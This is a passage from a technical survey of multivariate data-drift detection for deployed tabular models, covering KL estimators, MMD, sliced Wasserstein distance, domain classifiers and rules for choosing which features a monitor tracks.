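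Nearest-neighbour estimates do without cells. For each current row i, the monitor measures the distance ρ_i to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other current rows and the distance ν_i to its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference rows. If ν_i is the larger, reference rows are sparser there than current ones. With d features, n current rows and m reference rows,

KL(Q‖P) ≈ (d/n) · Σ_i log(ν_i / ρ_i) + log[ m / (n − 1) ]

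The formula includes the factor d because the volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of its radius. This factor also magnifies errors. With ten features, a reference neighbour that happens to be 10% farther away adds 10 · log 1.1 = 0.95 nats to that row's term. With 100 features, it adds 9.5 nats. Averaging over rows removes only part of this noise. The formula also breaks down when rows are exact duplicates, because the distance between them is zero, so it suits continuous features better than categorical ones. A monitor needs a separate method, such as a permutation test, to set a threshold for the score.

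A classifier can also estimate the divergence. Trained on reference rows labeled 0 and current rows labeled 1, it estimates the probability c(x) that a row x is current. If the windows are the same size, an ideal classifier gives c(x)/(1 − c(x)) = q(x)/p(x), and the average of log[c/(1 − c)] over held-out current rows estimates KL(Q‖P). In example (a), a row whose two features agree has c = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.25) = 0.615, and a row whose features differ has c = 0.286. Averaging the log-odds over current rows gives the exact divergence, 0.8 · log 1.6 + 0.2 · log 0.4 = 0.193 nats.

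An overconfident classifier can inflate this average. To correct this, the monitor can average the classifier's ratio c/(1 − c) over held-out reference rows and subtract the logarithm of the result from the original average. An ideal classifier's ratio equals q/p, which averages 1 over the reference distribution, so its correction is zero. With any other classifier, the corrected estimate can exceed the true divergence only through sampling error, but a weak classifier can still make it far too small. In example (a), neither feature is informative without the other, so logistic regression on the two raw features would give every row c = 0.5, and the estimated divergence would be zero.

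### Maximum mean discrepancy

To raise an alarm, a monitor doesn't need the KL divergence itself. It needs a quantity that is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the most common choice. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two rows are, such as the Gaussian kernel k(x,y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²). The score is 1 for identical rows and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth γ. With m reference rows x and n current rows y,

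MMD² = (1/m²) Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, x_j) + (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j k(y_i, y_j) − (2/mn) Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, y_j)

The squared maximum mean discrepancy uses a kernel to measure the similarity between data points. It is the average similarity within the reference window, plus the average within the current window, minus twice the average between the two windows. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) explain in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that with a "characteristic" kernel, such as the Gaussian, the population value is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

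In finite samples the value will differ from zero even without drift. A permutation test measures by how much:

1. Compute the MMD between the two windows.
2. Pool all the rows, shuffle them, call the first m "reference" and the rest "current", and compute the MMD again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, say 1,000.
4. Raise an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

The test assumes that without drift the order of the rows carries no information. If rows from the same hour resemble one another, shuffling breaks up these groups. The values computed after shuffling are then too small, and the monitor raises too many alarms.

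The kernel matrix for N total rows has N² entries, and each takes about d operations to compute. Two windows of 10,000 rows each need 400 million entries, or 3.2 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. However, the monitor has to compute this matrix only once. Hinder and colleagues write the statistic as wᵀKw, where K is the matrix and w contains 1/m for each reference row and −1/n for each current row, so each shuffle rearranges w and leaves K unchanged.

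#### Choosing the bandwidth

If the bandwidth γ is very small, each row resembles only itself, and if it is very large, all rows look alike. The usual default, the median heuristic, sets γ to the median distance between pairs of rows. Reddi and colleagues tried a range of bandwidths on simulated data. The median heuristic gave the highest power for Gaussian distributions with different means, but larger bandwidths were better for Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel. For distributions that differ in their means, Ramdas and Reddi (2015) derived in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* that the power of the Gaussian kernel in high dimension doesn't depend on the bandwidth once it is larger than the median heuristic's choice.

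That result shouldn't be assumed to hold for dependence changes. The dependence change in example (a) has a KL divergence of 0.193 nats, the same as a drift in which the first binary feature goes from 50% to 80% ones and the second, independent of it, stays at 50%. If a = exp(−1/γ²), the squared MMD is 0.09·(1 − a)² for the dependence change and 0.09·(1 − a²) for the change in one feature. At γ = 1 these are 0.036 and 0.078. At γ² = 10, roughly what the median heuristic would pick for a table of twenty such columns, they are 0.0008 and 0.016, so the value for the dependence change is about a twentieth of the other. MMD with a wide kernel mostly compares means, so a team that worries about dependence should also try bandwidths below the default, or run the test on small groups of related columns.

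#### Random Fourier features

Random Fourier features make the cost of MMD grow linearly with the number of rows. The monitor draws D random vectors ω_j, whose entries are normal with mean 0 and variance 2/γ², and D random offsets b_j between 0 and 2π. It then turns each row into D numbers,

z_j(x) = √(2/D) · cos(ω_j · x + b_j)

The sum of the products z_j(x)·z_j(y) equals the Gaussian kernel k(x,y) on average, with an error of about 1/√D. The squared MMD is therefore approximately the squared distance between the average z of the reference rows and the average z of the current rows, so the monitor doesn't have to compare rows in pairs.

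The approximation takes about N·D·d operations, compared with N²·d for the exact test. For 20,000 rows, eleven columns and D = 500, that is 110 million operations instead of 4.4 billion. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) limited the exact test to samples of 3,000 rows but ran the approximation, with D = 200, on a table of 137.5 million rows. The approximation was the most consistent of the five tests tried on that table.

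A monitor that keeps the same ω and b can also store D totals and a row count for each hour, then add these up later to compare any two periods without having kept the rows. However, for any fixed set of ω and b, some changes leave all D averages the same, so the guarantee that MMD responds to every difference holds only in the limit as D grows.

### Sliced Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is easy to compute for one column because it only requires sorting. The sliced version reduces many columns to one. The monitor draws a random direction u of length 1, computes the weighted sum u·x for every row, and takes the Wasserstein distance between the two windows' sums. It repeats this for P directions and averages the results. Pullu and colleagues used 100 directions.

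The distribution of a weighted sum of two features depends on their correlation as well as on their separate distributions. Suppose the correlation between two normally distributed features, each with variance 1, changes from 0.5 to −0.5. Neither feature's histogram changes, but the variance along the diagonal direction falls from 1.5 to 0.5, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.41 in that direction.

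When a table has many features, averaging across random directions dilutes a drift that affects only one feature. If one feature's mean moves by a full standard deviation, the average shift across random directions is 0.64 standard deviations with two features, 0.26 with ten and 0.08 with a hundred. A fixed threshold therefore takes a larger drift to reach as features are added. Pullu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05. With ten features, a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation in one of them would just about reach it, but with a hundred, the shift would have to be more than half a standard deviation. They describe the result as a distance signal, since a fixed threshold doesn't control the false positive rate. A permutation test would control it, but the sorting would have to be repeated for every shuffle.

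Some monitors choose the directions from the data. *Adaptive Bernstein Change Detector for High-Dimensional Data Streams* describes one called PCA-CD, which uses principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. It estimates a KL divergence for each component and raises an alarm if the largest exceeds a threshold. In the example above, the principal components are the two diagonals, so PCA-CD would work well. In example (a), the reference features are independent and equally variable, so the data vary equally in every direction. PCA may then return the original two columns, and the monitor would miss the drift.

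### Domain classifiers

The model from the density-ratio method can be used more simply, as a domain classifier. If it can tell current rows from reference rows better than chance, the two distributions must differ. The monitor trains the model on part of each window and measures its accuracy on the rest. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2021) uses a binomial test, which calculates the probability that guessing would do at least as well. With equal numbers of held-out rows from each window, an accuracy of about 56% is significant at the 5% level for 200 rows in total, and about 53% for 1,000.

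The classifier must be tested on held-out rows, because a flexible model can memorise its training rows and separate two identical distributions perfectly. Hinder and colleagues recommend k-fold evaluation, which avoids wasting data by holding out each row once. Any column that rises with time, such as a row number, has to be removed, or the classifier will detect "drift" in every comparison.

No classifier can have an expected accuracy above ½ + ½·TV, where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of |q(x) − p(x)| over all possible rows. In example (a) TV is 0.3, so the best accuracy is 65%, and a few hundred rows are more than enough to detect the shift. If instead 2% of current rows belong to a new kind of customer and nothing else changes, the best accuracy is 51%, and the binomial test needs about 15,000 held-out rows to detect the change 80% of the time. A rule that looks for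 previously unseen categories might catch the same change from a single row.

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt compared a random-forest domain classifier with several other detectors on 21 tabular datasets, using samples of 10 to 2,000 rows and ten kinds of artificial shift. Averaged over datasets and shifts, the domain classifier and the simpler per-feature KS tests were among the most accurate single methods. However, the shifts favoured the KS tests because they involved removing part of a class, adding noise to features, or sampling some rows more often than others, all of which usually alter marginal distributions. The results are therefore little evidence about shifts that change only the dependence between features. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also note that the monitor has to retrain the classifier for every new window, which is a practical drawback.

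### A controlled comparison

The journal version of the survey by Hinder and colleagues, Part A (2024), includes an experiment that does isolate dependence. It uses three artificial datasets, each with two features that drift abruptly:

- Points spread evenly over a square, which the drift shifts along its diagonal. Both marginal distributions change.
- Normally distributed points with correlated features. The drift reverses the sign of the correlation, so the marginals stay the same.
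- Points from two overlapping squares, which the drift rotates by 90 degrees. This also affects only the dependence.

They also added features that never drift, three by default. They cut each 750-row stream into overlapping chunks of 150 or 250 rows and ran each setting 500 times. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a chunk with drift gets a higher drift score than a chunk without. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Because ROC-AUC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, it measures how good a detector could be with a well-chosen one.

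The detectors were per-feature KS tests, MMD, a domain classifier called D3 (with either logistic regression or a random forest), and three methods that don't require a preset split point within a chunk. ShapeDD computes MMD between adjacent windows along the stream and looks for the characteristic peak that an abrupt drift produces. DAWIDD tests whether rows depend on their arrival times. KCpD, a clustering method, divides the stream into segments of similar rows.

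When only the dependence changed, the KS tests performed close to chance, as the theory predicts. D3 with a random forest had similar trouble even though it receives all the columns at once, probably because a decision tree splits on one feature at a time. If neither feature separates the windows by itself, no first split is better than another, and the tree may never reach the combination that matters. The kernel methods did not have this problem. Giving a test every column therefore doesn't guarantee that it will detect a change in dependence. In further D3 runs, a nearest-neighbour classifier was the best of four models on the correlation dataset and the worst on the shifted square, so a team that uses a domain classifier should check it on an artificial dependence change.

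Every method got worse as the number of non-drifting features grew. Hinder and colleagues attribute the kernel methods' decline to the Gaussian kernel, which weights all features equally. The random forest's decline surprised them more, since trees are supposed to ignore irrelevant features. The KS tests got worse because of multiple testing. The survey advises selecting or constructing suitable features before testing.

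D3, MMD and KS also became much more reliable when the boundary between the two windows coincided with the drift, which helps explain why ShapeDD did well. But ShapeDD relies on drifts being abrupt and far apart. When several drifts are likely in quick succession, Hinder and colleagues prefer methods such as DAWIDD that analyse the whole chunk.

The experiment also included models that score how unusual each row is, such as density estimates and isolation forests. These did so poorly that the experiment had to use a default drift four times as strong, and the survey advises against using them for monitoring.

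The authors describe their datasets as comparably simple. The chunks are small by commercial standards, and the extra features are pure noise, which makes for a harder test than a real table where many columns are correlated. The methods may well rank differently on other data.

### Why power falls as features are added

The decline also occurs with other detectors. In the earlier example, one feature's mean moves by 0.1 standard deviations between two windows of 2,000 rows, and all features are independent. The joint test again uses the sum of squared differences.

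| Features tested | Power of the joint test | Power of the per-feature test, with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 89% |
| 10 | 54% | 64% |
| 100 | 17% | 37% |

When drift is concentrated in a few features, each of the others adds noise to the joint test's sum but no evidence of drift. When fifty features all moved slightly, the same test was far more powerful than per-feature tests (96% against 38%). Which kind of test is more powerful depends on whether the drift is concentrated or spread out, which nobody knows beforehand.

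*Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams* (Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) proves a general result for a popular family of monitors. These monitors fit a density p to the reference data, compute the log-likelihood L = log p(x) of every row, and test whether L has changed between the windows. The paper measures the size of the drift by the symmetric KL divergence, sKL = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P), which is the quantity PSI computes for binned data. It measures detectability by a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared change in the mean of L divided by the sum of its variances in the two windows.

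The theorem assumes Gaussian reference data and drift that moves or rotates the distribution without stretching it. The change in the mean of L is then at most sKL. The variance of L is d/2, because L is a constant minus half the sum of d squared standard normal variables. The ratio is therefore at most 2·sKL²/d. For sKL = 1, which for a single feature means a shift of one standard deviation, the bound is 2 with one feature, 0.2 with ten and 0.02 with a hundred. The bound does not depend on how many features drift. The argument also works for other distributions if the features are independent, since the variances of their log-likelihoods add.

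Simulations with 500 rows per window and up to 128 features confirmed the loss, even when the monitor knew the true reference density. The loss was worse when the monitor had to estimate the density. Alippi and colleagues then added artificial drifts of about the same size to two real datasets, one of 11 laboratory measurements of white wines and one of 50 measurements from a particle-physics experiment. By about ten features, both tests had lost almost half their power. These experiments don't assume that the features are Gaussian or independent, but they use mixtures of Gaussians to create the drift and to compute L.

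They conclude that the limitation is intrinsic to monitoring the log-likelihood. They are right to restrict the claim to that method, because a t-test on the one column that drifts has the same power whether the table has one column or a hundred. Log-likelihood monitors can also miss a drift when different rows were equally probable in the reference window. In example (a), all four combinations had probability 0.25 in that window, so every row has the same log-likelihood before and after the drift, and the monitor detects nothing.

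Reddi and colleagues make a similar case about MMD. The true MMD can shrink towards zero as features are added, which makes it harder to distinguish from zero even though the error in estimating it doesn't grow. Many people believed that kernel tests worked well in high dimension, partly because the error doesn't grow. Some of the supporting experiments had also shifted the mean of every feature, so the total drift grew with the number of features. Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison holds the KL divergence constant as features are added.

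For two Gaussian distributions with the same variance σ² in every direction and means a distance Δ apart, KL is Δ²/(2σ²) for any number of features, while

MMD² ≈ Δ² / [ γ² · (1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(d/2 + 1) ]

Suppose Δ and σ are both 1, so that KL is 0.5. With γ = √d, roughly the median heuristic, the formula gives 0.033 for ten features and 0.0036 for a hundred, declining in proportion to 1/d. With γ fixed at 1, it gives 0.0014 for ten features and less than 10⁻²⁴ for a hundred. In their simulations, power fell as dimension rose at every bandwidth. This held for Gaussian and Laplace distributions with different means and for Gaussian distributions that differed in the variance of one feature. They present this as a demonstration in particular cases and say a complete theory is still missing.

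Tests designed specifically for changes in means have much the same difficulty. Ramdas and Reddi found that kernel tests adapt automatically to this simpler problem, even though they can also detect other kinds of change. The kernel's generality is therefore not the main reason for the loss.

Alippi et al. and Reddi et al. both hold the size of the drift constant as they add features. By the chain rule, however, an added feature can increase the joint divergence, and the test gains power if the feature adds enough evidence of its own. A feature that repeats information in the others, or that never drifts, only adds noise.

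In the table below, N is the total number of rows in the two windows, d the number of features, D the number of random Fourier features, and P the number of directions. The compute estimates leave out constant factors.

| Joint test | What it needs | What it can detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL on tree bins | few features or very many rows; a bootstrap threshold | changes that move rows between cells, but nothing in a feature the tree never cuts | N·log N per tree, plus a recount for each bootstrap sample |
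| KL from nearest neighbours | continuous features on comparable scales; no duplicate rows | changes in local density, including dependence; very noisy when d is large | N²·d |
| KL from a classifier | held-out rows and well-calibrated probabilities | any change the chosen model can learn | one training run per comparison |
| Exact MMD | comparable scales, a bandwidth, rows without time structure | any change in principle; mainly changes in means when the bandwidth is large | N²·d, plus N² per shuffle |
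| MMD with random Fourier features | the same, plus a choice of D | nearly the same as exact MMD if D is large | N·D·d, plus N·D per shuffle |
| Sliced Wasserstein | comparable scales; a threshold that suits d | any change in principle, but diluted if few features drift | N·P·(d + log N), plus repeated sorting for a permutation test |
| Domain classifier with accuracy test | held-out rows; no columns that rise with time | changes the model can learn, unless they affect only a small share of rows | one training run per comparison |
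| Log-likelihood under a reference density | a good density model of the reference data | changes that make rows more or less likely under that model | N·d² for a Gaussian model, after fitting |

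## Choosing which input features to track

Each added column that doesn't drift reduces a monitor's power, but leaving a column out may cause the monitor to miss the next drift. The best subset depends on the future distribution, so teams can't identify it in advance and instead use rules of thumb. They track the whole table, the model's most important features, columns from unreliable sources, groups of columns that interact, or variables outside the model that indicate a change in population.

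### The whole table

The simplest rule is to check every column the model receives. Its main advantage is that the team doesn't have to guess where the next drift will occur. *Drifter* (Škrlj, Ki-Tov and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system at Outbrain, an online advertising company whose models can have hundreds of features. For each feature, the system records coverage (the share of rows that contain a value), cardinality (the number of distinct values) and some statistics of the distribution. It raises an alarm when one of these changes more than expected. One instance needs less than a gigabyte of memory and two processor threads.

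Coverage and cardinality checks take little enough computation to run on every column, but they are coarse. If all incomes doubled, both numbers would stay the same. A full distribution test on every column would detect the change, but running that many tests would reduce the power to detect smaller drifts.

### The model's most important features

The most popular way to shorten the list of features to track is to rank them by how much the model relies on them. DataRobot's dashboard plots each tracked feature's drift against its importance. DataRobot advises users to investigate immediately when an important feature drifts past the threshold, and to monitor closely when a less important one does.

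There are two common measures of importance. Permutation importance requires held-out rows with known outcomes. A column's importance is the drop in the model's performance on these rows when that column's values are shuffled among them. In example (a), where the model flags a purchase if the phone and the purchase are in different places, shuffling either column changes half of the flags.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) doesn't need outcomes. It takes one prediction and divides the difference between it and the average prediction among the features. The share of feature j is

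φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features other than j. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep this row's values and the rest vary as in the reference data. The formula averages the change in expected output when feature j is revealed, over every possible order of revealing the features.

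For a flagged purchase in example (a), the model's output is 1 and its average output is 0.5. In either order, the first feature leaves the expected output at 0.5 and the second raises it to 1, so each feature gets (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. Averaging the absolute value of φ_j over many rows gives a ranking of features for the whole model. TreeSHAP is a fast version for models built from decision trees.

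The argument for the rule is that a change in a column the model ignores cannot alter any prediction, so an alarm about it mostly wastes time. But the ranking has several weaknesses as a guide to monitoring.

Near-copies of a feature share its importance. Suppose a least-squares model uses income, and the pipeline then stores income in two identical columns that each get half the weight. Shuffling one copy raises squared error by only a quarter as much as shuffling the single column did. With six copies that split the weight equally, the fraction is a thirty-sixth, and income may drop off the list. Average SHAP values fall less, to a half with two copies and a sixth with six.

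Permutation importance is also a poor match for the tests that usually follow it. Shuffling a column leaves its marginal distribution unchanged, so the score measures the damage from a change in dependence, which a per-feature test on that column cannot detect. Example (a) has this problem, even though the importance rule picks the right two columns.

When a model has many features, a short list can also leave out most of what influences its predictions. The model in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) had 376 features, and the top five accounted for only 18% of the total attribution. More than 360 features had some influence.

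Finally, importance rankings can become outdated. DataRobot computes its scores from the training data. *FORTE* (2026) describes a system for retiring features from recommender models. The system instead recomputes importance on a schedule, using the model currently in production. By default, a feature becomes a candidate for removal only if its importance has been low on average, has stayed near the bottom of the ranking and hasn't been rising. These conditions must hold for every model output and every lookback period. One feature in the paper ranked low throughout, but its importance varied substantially. It would be sensible for a team to apply the same conditions before dropping a column from its monitor.

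### A simulated change in a causal link

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, tested what happens when the most important feature keeps its distribution but loses some of its meaning. They used 22 inputs from a mental health survey of technology workers to predict whether each respondent had sought treatment.

The researchers first inferred a causal graph, using an algorithm that tests which variables are independent once others are known. They then fitted each variable as a regression on its direct causes plus noise, which gave them a simulator of the survey. Finally, they trained a classifier on the real data and left it unchanged while they altered the simulator.

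The simulated change involved `work_interfere`, the respondent's answer about whether a mental health condition interferes with work. In the scenario, people still report interference but become less likely to seek professional help. The simulator multiplied the relevant coefficients by 1 + δ, with δ going from 0 to −0.5 in 20 steps, and generated 500 rows at each step. The classifier's accuracy fell from 79% to 70%, and its precision, the share of flagged people who had sought treatment, fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

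Lafrance and colleagues had set 0.7 as the lowest acceptable precision, 40% better than guessing. In their main run, precision fell and stayed below that level once the link was about 35% weaker. They repeated the run 50 times and got a 95% interval of 21% to 44%, so they recommend treating the 35% figure as an order of magnitude. With three alternative causal graphs, one of them deliberately implausible, the figure stayed between 30% and 40%.

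The monitors' readings at the 21 steps, including the starting point, were as follows:

| Columns tested | Jensen–Shannon divergence, alarm at 0.1 | KS test, significant below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| `work_interfere` | at most 0.013 | p-value never below 0.24 |
| Treatment (the outcome) | at most 0.018 | one p-value of 0.004, the rest above 0.05 |
| All 22 inputs, largest reading | above 0.1 at 14 steps | at least one significant input at 9 steps |

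A monitor based on the reconstruction error from principal components never raised an alarm.

Lafrance and colleagues correctly conclude that standard monitors give no reliable signal of this drift, but that result follows from the experiment's design. Treatment is the last variable in the graph and affects none of the others, so weakening its link to `work_interfere` cannot change any input. This is pure concept drift, and any selection of input columns would have missed it, so the experiment is no evidence that another selection rule would do better than selecting by importance.

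The last row of the table shows that a monitor with one fixed threshold for all 22 inputs would have raised an alarm at two-thirds of the steps, including two at which precision was still close to its starting value. The paper calls these alarms sporadic and attributes them to sampling noise. Noise alone seems unlikely to explain them, because it would average only about 0.005 for a ten-bin column with 500 rows per window. The age column is a more likely cause. Its KS distance was 0.063 before the drift began and never fell below 0.055, which suggests that the simulated ages never quite matched the reference ages. Whatever the cause, the alarms were unrelated to the change that damaged the classifier, and a team that tracks every column should expect some alarms like these.

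The study also compared SHAP rankings with the effect of weakening each feature's causal link. `work_interfere` ranked first, with an average attribution of 2.06, about six times that of the runner-up. Of the five highest-ranked features, it was the only one whose weakened link pushed precision below 0.7. The other four links could lose half their strength without precision falling that far. Lafrance and colleagues take this as a sign that SHAP rankings don't separate dangerous dependencies from harmless ones. But it counts in the ranking's favour that it put the dangerous feature first by a wide margin. They didn't test any feature below fifth place, so the study doesn't show whether the importance rule would have left out a column that mattered.

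### Stable attributions under drift

Some teams also use changes in feature importance to detect drift, on the theory that the ranking should change when the data do. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested this with two kinds of tree model on five datasets with artificial noise added and on a consumer survey whose data had shifted because of COVID-19. They compared the top features by TreeSHAP before and after the shift.

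The clearest case is a random forest on synthetic data. Gaussian noise lowered its ROC-AUC from 0.947 to 0.846, but the top five features and their order stayed the same. On the consumer survey, a different kind of noise lowered a boosted-tree model's ROC-AUC from 0.854 to 0.795 and again left the top five unchanged.

The rest of the evidence is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. The same five features stayed on top in nine of the ten runs with Gaussian noise, but in eight of those nine the ROC-AUC fell by no more than 0.013. Performance had barely changed in those eight runs, so the stable ranking was not misleading about it. When noise seriously degraded both models' performance on a dataset about crime in US communities, only one of the top three features stayed in the top three.

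In a separate run on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, Zafar and colleagues made only age and race drift. The share of negative cases that the model wrongly flagged rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the privileged group, while accuracy fell by about four percentage points in each group. Age was not among the top five features by TreeSHAP before or after the drift, so a monitor limited to those five would not have tracked it. Because age and race drifted together, the run doesn't show how much of the harm came from age alone.

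Zafar and colleagues propose raising an alarm if any one of several signals changes: the TreeSHAP ranking, the ranking from a decision tree fitted to imitate the model, a multivariate drift test, or a performance estimate based on the model's confidence. This combination raised an alarm in all 22 of their runs, but every run contained drift, so its false positive rate is unknown. They acknowledge that it may raise too many alarms. The imitation tree's ranking seems especially unstable. In one run, only two of its top five features stayed in the top five, although the model's ROC-AUC had not changed.

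A stable feature ranking is poor evidence that the data are stable. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) used SHAP to rank the features of an industrial model that predicts flue gas differential pressure. The order of the main features stayed nearly the same through several model updates, even though both the inputs and their relationship to the outcome had drifted.

### What importance can still contribute

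None of this refutes the basic argument for importance, which is about covariate drift. If P(Y|X) stays the same, input drift matters to the model's users through the predictions it changes, and importance gives a rough idea of which features could change them. But the usual scores measure how much a feature changes the predictions within the reference data, while monitoring requires an estimate of how much it could change them after a drift.

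In a constructed example, a lending model adds 10 percentage points to an applicant's estimated default risk if nobody has verified the applicant's income, which is true of 0.5% of applicants in the reference data. For a yes-or-no feature with effect b and share p, the average absolute SHAP value is 2·b·p·(1 − p), or about 0.1 percentage points here. Another yes-or-no feature is true of half of applicants and adds only 1 point, but its average absolute SHAP value is 0.5, so it ranks far higher. If the verification service fails and marks everyone as unverified, the average estimate rises by 9.95 points, while a change in the higher-ranked feature could move the average by at most 0.5 points.

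When a model adds up separate effects, the change in its average prediction due to one feature is at most

(largest effect − smallest effect) · TV

where TV is the total variation distance between that feature's reference and current distributions. A team can therefore supplement the importance ranking with each feature's range of effects. For models with interactions, it can set a column to plausible extreme values and record how far the predictions move. A feature with a wide range belongs on the short list even if its average importance is low.

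### Sources, interactions and populations

Another rule is to choose features by their source. The team traces each feature to its source, notes who can change it and how the team would find out, and tracks those that depend on outside suppliers or on several teams. Many sudden changes are pipeline faults, which are more likely where responsibility is divided. Škrlj and colleagues report a case in which a feature that several teams had helped put into production went missing for a while. It was one of the more relevant features, so the model's quality suffered after a slight delay. The feature's coverage showed the gap immediately.

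This rule fails when the population changes, because a reliable column records new kinds of customers as accurately as old ones. The published support is also thin, because the account comes from the system's builders and gives no counts of missed faults or false alarms.

Tracking interacting features together helps detect changes in how they depend on each other. The team lists pairs or small groups of features that matter in combination, such as debt and income, and runs a joint test on each group. In their survey, Hinder and colleagues recommend feature-by-feature analysis only when nobody expects the drift to affect correlations. Testing small groups also avoids the loss of statistical power that comes with running a joint test on many features at once.

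Choosing the groups is difficult. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, far too many to test. Picking pairs that are strongly correlated in the reference data would miss example (a), where the features were independent until the drift. Tracking pairs also isn't always enough. Suppose three binary features are independent and evenly split, and then only the combinations with an even number of ones remain. Each pair has the same distribution as before, but the joint KL divergence is log 2, or 0.693 nats. Knowledge of how the model combines its inputs is probably the best guide, though relying on it will still miss some changes.

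Variables outside the model can reveal a change that the inputs don't, as the factory did in example (b). In another constructed example, a lender's model doesn't use the sales channel. Among applicants with the same inputs, 4% of those who come directly default, compared with 8% of those who come through brokers. If brokers' share rises from 20% to 50%, the default rate rises from 4.8% to 6%, even if the distribution of every input, alone and jointly, stays the same. If the lender records the channel, a test on that column with 100 rows per window would almost always detect the shift, months before the first defaults.

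Region, marketing campaign and app version can serve the same purpose. The rule can flag harmless changes, as it would if brokers' customers defaulted at the same rate as everyone else. An alarm on one of these columns is therefore a reason to look at the new group separately.

### Letting the data select the columns

Hinder and Hammer (2023), in *Feature Selection for Concept Drift Detection*, select features from the data being tested instead of using a fixed list. They measure the drift in a set of features F by its mutual information with arrival time, I(X_F; T). A feature counts as drifting if adding it to some set of other features increases this mutual information. In example (a), both features qualify even though neither histogram changes, because each adds information about time once the other is known.

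Like the KL divergence, this quantity never falls when a feature is added. Hinder and Hammer credit Webb and colleagues (2017) with a similar result for total variation distance on discrete data. When a team measures drift over different subsets of columns, the useful comparison is therefore the share of the full table's score that each subset keeps.

Under this definition, choosing which features to track is ordinary feature selection with arrival time as the target. Hinder and Hammer train an ensemble of decision trees to predict a row's arrival time from its features, rank the features by importance for that task, and run a drift test on the top few. These importance scores do not take the deployed model into account.

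They tried this on eleven datasets, using samples of 250 rows with either one abrupt drift in the middle or none, and added up to 250 noise columns that never drift. The results for weather data from Nebraska, measured by ROC-AUC, show the benefit:

| Test and columns used | No noise columns | 250 noise columns |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, all columns | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| MMD, the top-ranked column only | 0.91 | 0.89 |
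| KS tests, all columns | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| KS tests, top ten columns | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Selecting features substantially improved MMD, whose performance had fallen almost to chance, but made little difference to the KS tests. On a forest cover dataset, where MMD was already doing well, the gain was smaller.

In production, this method will find "drift" too often if the monitor selects the most suspicious columns and tests them on the same rows, because some column always looks suspicious by chance. ROC-AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. The monitor can avoid the false alarms by selecting columns on half the rows and testing them on the other half, or by repeating the selection inside every shuffle of a permutation test. The experiments also gave the location of the split between old and new data to the drift test, but not to the selection step.

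The same idea can help explain a drift after an alarm. In *On the Fine Structure of Drifting Features*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) do this by separating the features that introduce a drift from those that merely follow it.

### Columns to exclude or transform

Some columns should never enter a drift test in raw form. A timestamp, for example, always identifies when a row arrived, so under Hinder and Hammer's definition it always drifts. It will top every ranking, including the one their method produces.

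The team can convert **timestamps** into a feature that should be stable, such as the hour of the day or the delay between an event and its arrival in the database. Both windows need to cover whole days if the team tracks the hour, or whole weeks if it tracks the weekday.

Running counters, such as order numbers and lifetime totals, rise with time by construction. The useful quantity is usually the change since the previous record, such as purchases per month instead of purchases to date. Account age is a less obvious case. If a lender opened two years ago and gains few new customers, the average age of its accounts grows by almost a month every month.

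**Identifiers.** Every application number is new, so a histogram comparison always gives the largest possible difference. Zafar and colleagues removed such columns before their experiments. The monitor should still check that identifiers have the right format and are unique, because duplicates often mean the pipeline has loaded a file twice.

**Categorical features with many values.** Features such as employer name and merchant code produce a lot of noise. With 500 equally common employers and 10,000 rows in each window, the average PSI without drift is about 0.10 under the formula given earlier, which is Lewis's lower cut-off. Grouping employers by industry, or keeping the most common names and pooling the rest, reduces the noise but hides movement within a group. The share of rows with a name that never occurred in the reference window is also worth tracking separately.

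When several features are near-duplicates, it is enough to run drift tests on one of them, preferably the one with the most weight in the model. If the copies should obey an exact relationship, the monitor should check that relationship on every row, because a conversion error in one copy could otherwise go unnoticed.

In joint tests, columns with extreme values, such as a few very large incomes, can dominate the distances between rows. It helps to take logarithms of those columns, then put all columns on the same scale using the reference window's mean and standard deviation.

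### A lending table in three layers

The following table is a made-up example. A lender receives 2,000 applications a week and predicts default from seven of the ten columns in its data. The table's third column gives each feature's share of the model's total average SHAP value.

| Column | Source | Share of SHAP | Validity check | Own drift test | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application number | lender | not in model | unique, correct format | no | no |
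| Submission time | lender | not in model | falls within the current window | no | no |
| Credit score | credit bureau | 40% | within the bureau's scale | yes | yes |
| Monthly debt payments | credit bureau | 18% | present, not negative | yes | yes |
| Monthly income | applicant | 12% | present, plausible range | yes | yes |
| Annual income | computed | 12% | equals 12 times monthly income | no | no |
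| Loan amount | applicant | 10% | within the product's limits | yes | yes |
| Employer | applicant | 7% | share of unseen names | no | no |
| Income verified | outside service | 1% | yes or no, never blank | yes | no |
| Sales channel | lender | not in model | known channel | yes | no |

The layers are a synthesis of the arguments above, not an established standard, and none of the studies cited here tested the combination.

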